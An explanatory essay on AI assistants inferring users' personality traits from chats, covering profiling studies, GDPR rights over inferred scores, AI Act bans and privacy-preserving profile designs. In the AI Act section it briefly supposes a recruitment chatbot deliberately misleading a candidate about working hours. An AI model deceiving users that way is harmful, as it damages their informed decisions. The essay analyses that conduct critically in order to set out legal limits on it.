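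The model made many errors that followed stereotypes, such as classifying people as men because they asked technical questions or as American because they wrote fluent English. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A model that estimates personality from chats could make similar mistakes, for instance by scoring people as disagreeable because their technical messages are blunt.

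For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also predicted religion and voting preference. Their predictions of religion from ChatGPT logs scored 0.71 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Always answering "Hindu" would score the same if about 80 per cent of the participants were Hindu, as in India as a whole.

The results show that removing explicit details from chat logs doesn't prevent profiling, which is a good reason to restrict what recipients of shared logs may do with them. The study did not identify anyone by name, and knowing that a log belongs to a Nigerian woman in her twenties still leaves millions of candidates. It also did not test personality, which Cögendez and colleagues inferred with limited success from the chats of 668 ChatGPT users.

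### Is an inferred trait personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as preferences, reliability or behaviour. Estimating a user's neuroticism from their messages is profiling, and so is automatically scoring a questionnaire the user fills in. The GDPR allows profiling but requires a legal basis for it, such as consent, a contract or the company's legitimate interests.

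A trait score linked to Ana's account is personal data even if it is wrong. The EU's Court of Justice held in the 2017 Nowak case that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person it describes. An assistant's provider can usually identify its account holders, so the change would make little difference to trait scores linked to accounts.

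The special categories, which have stricter rules, include health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but not personality. A score for extraversion therefore has only ordinary protection. Neuroticism is a harder case because its facets include anxiety and depression. A system that used the score to estimate Ana's risk of depression would almost certainly be processing health data, while one that used it only to choose a calmer tone might not be. The Court has interpreted the special categories broadly, holding in a 2023 case against Meta that the restrictions apply even if the sensitive information revealed is incorrect. A cautious company would therefore ask for explicit consent before inferring neuroticism.

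The table lists the main rights that Ana would have.

| Right | What Ana can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her score, with its purpose, source and storage period | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
| Correction (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example after she withdraws consent | The company may have another legal basis for keeping it |
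| Restriction (Article 18) | Limits on using the score while the company checks a dispute about its accuracy | Usually temporary |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to the profiling unless the company has compelling grounds | Doesn't apply to processing based on consent or a contract |

A company cannot cite compelling grounds to refuse an objection to the use of personal data for direct marketing. It normally has one month to respond to any of these requests, and can take two more if the case is complex.

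The right a user needs depends on the company's legal basis for using their data. Under EU and UK law, Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, so a user could withdraw that consent. But Google cites legitimate interests for customising its services with past conversations, so a user would have to object to that use. Most users probably couldn't tell which of the two uses had shaped a particular answer.

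Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities apply the GDPR's rights of correction and erasure to an inferred profile or score as well as to the data behind it. Zaman and Garimella, citing legal scholars, therefore go too far when they argue that the GDPR offers virtually no protection for inferred data. Protection is still weaker in some ways. For example, the right to move data to another service covers what the user provided but not what the company inferred from it.

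The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing a reassuring tone for a user would not fall under this restriction, but automatically refusing them insurance because of their personality score probably would.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and the bans described here have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

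Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

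Matching an advertisement to Ana's personality would rarely meet all these conditions, especially as the persuasion trials found small effects. The recruitment chatbot would be more likely to meet them if it deliberately misled her about the working hours and she gave up a secure job as a result. A separate ban covers exploiting a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. High neuroticism is not on that list, although a mental illness could count as a disability.

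Another ban covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or on assessing their "personality traits and characteristics". The police could not use a system that flagged Tom as a likely offender just because he scored low on agreeableness. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" also allows a trait score to be one factor among others, which is a weakness if the other factors add little.

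### Tom disputes his score

Suppose Tom requests his data and finds the entry "neuroticism: high". His questionnaire score is below average, and he tells the company the entry is false. The assistant had inferred it mainly from messages he sent before his operation.

Some errors would be easy to correct. If the company had scored messages that a user's daughter wrote on his account, it could remove them and recalculate. It could also recalculate with the scale reversed if it had confused emotional stability with neuroticism.

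The dispute is harder if the model worked as intended. Suppose it placed Tom 1.5 standard deviations above the average user. If its scores correlate with self-reports at 0.12, as GPT-4's did after it had given users ordinary help, the best estimate of his self-report is only 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18 standard deviations above average, and the chance that it is above average is 57 per cent. The company should therefore have recorded "57 per cent likely to be above average". Tom's low questionnaire score wouldn't prove that estimate wrong, since 43 per cent of people with the same estimate score below average. But the company stored "high", which recorded a weak guess as a fact. It can correct that inaccuracy without settling what Tom is really like.

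The company might reply that the entry accurately records what its model estimated in March. The Nowak case partly supports this. The Court held that an exam candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers, because those answers accurately show what he knew at the time. But it also held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. The company can therefore keep the old estimate, with a date, if it keeps Tom's entry only to audit its model, but it should take his new evidence into account if it uses the entry to decide how to talk to him today.

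Tom could be wrong about himself, since self-reports and friends' ratings often disagree. But an assistant meant to help him has little reason to overrule his description of himself. If he says he is usually calm and wants brief answers, it should keep its answers brief until he asks for something else or shows that he wants it.

The correction also has to last. A background process that rereads Tom's old chats could infer a "high" score again the following week. To prevent this, the company would have to exclude those chats or store an instruction not to estimate this trait. That instruction would also be data about him, but much less revealing than the score.

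### Four designs for a profile

Asking users to fill in a questionnaire is the most open way to get trait scores. They know what they are providing, can refuse, and get more accurate scores than a model could infer from ordinary chats. The sixty-item version takes perhaps ten minutes, which is not long for someone who wants a personality-based assistant. The scores can still become outdated.

An editable profile takes less effort at the start. It works only if the system shows everything it uses, which OpenAI's summary doesn't do. A good display of Tom's score would include its uncertainty, the messages it was based on, and a button to stop further estimates. User approval is a weak test of accuracy, though, as the lenient ratings in the study by Matšenas and colleagues suggest.

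Keeping the profile on the user's device protects it if someone breaks into the company's servers. Tom's phone could store the score and send only an instruction such as "be brief". But if the language model runs on the company's servers, his messages still go there, and the company could infer the trait from them. Zaman and Hoque suggest removing sensitive details on the device before sending a message, or using a local model for health questions. Dash and colleagues tested having a model rewrite "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about quitting. More than 94 per cent of such rewrites prevented the sensitive detail from being linked to the user. However, the assistant can then no longer tailor its advice to someone who is struggling to quit.

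The last design stores only preferences that users state, such as "keep plans short", and infers no traits. Since trait scores from ordinary chats are so inaccurate and predict preferences so weakly, most users would probably lose little. This seems the best default, with a questionnaire for people who want one. The rule would have to cover computing, storing and sharing trait scores, all of which an auditor could check. It couldn't sensibly forbid a model from responding to how someone sounds, because Tom needed that the night before his operation.
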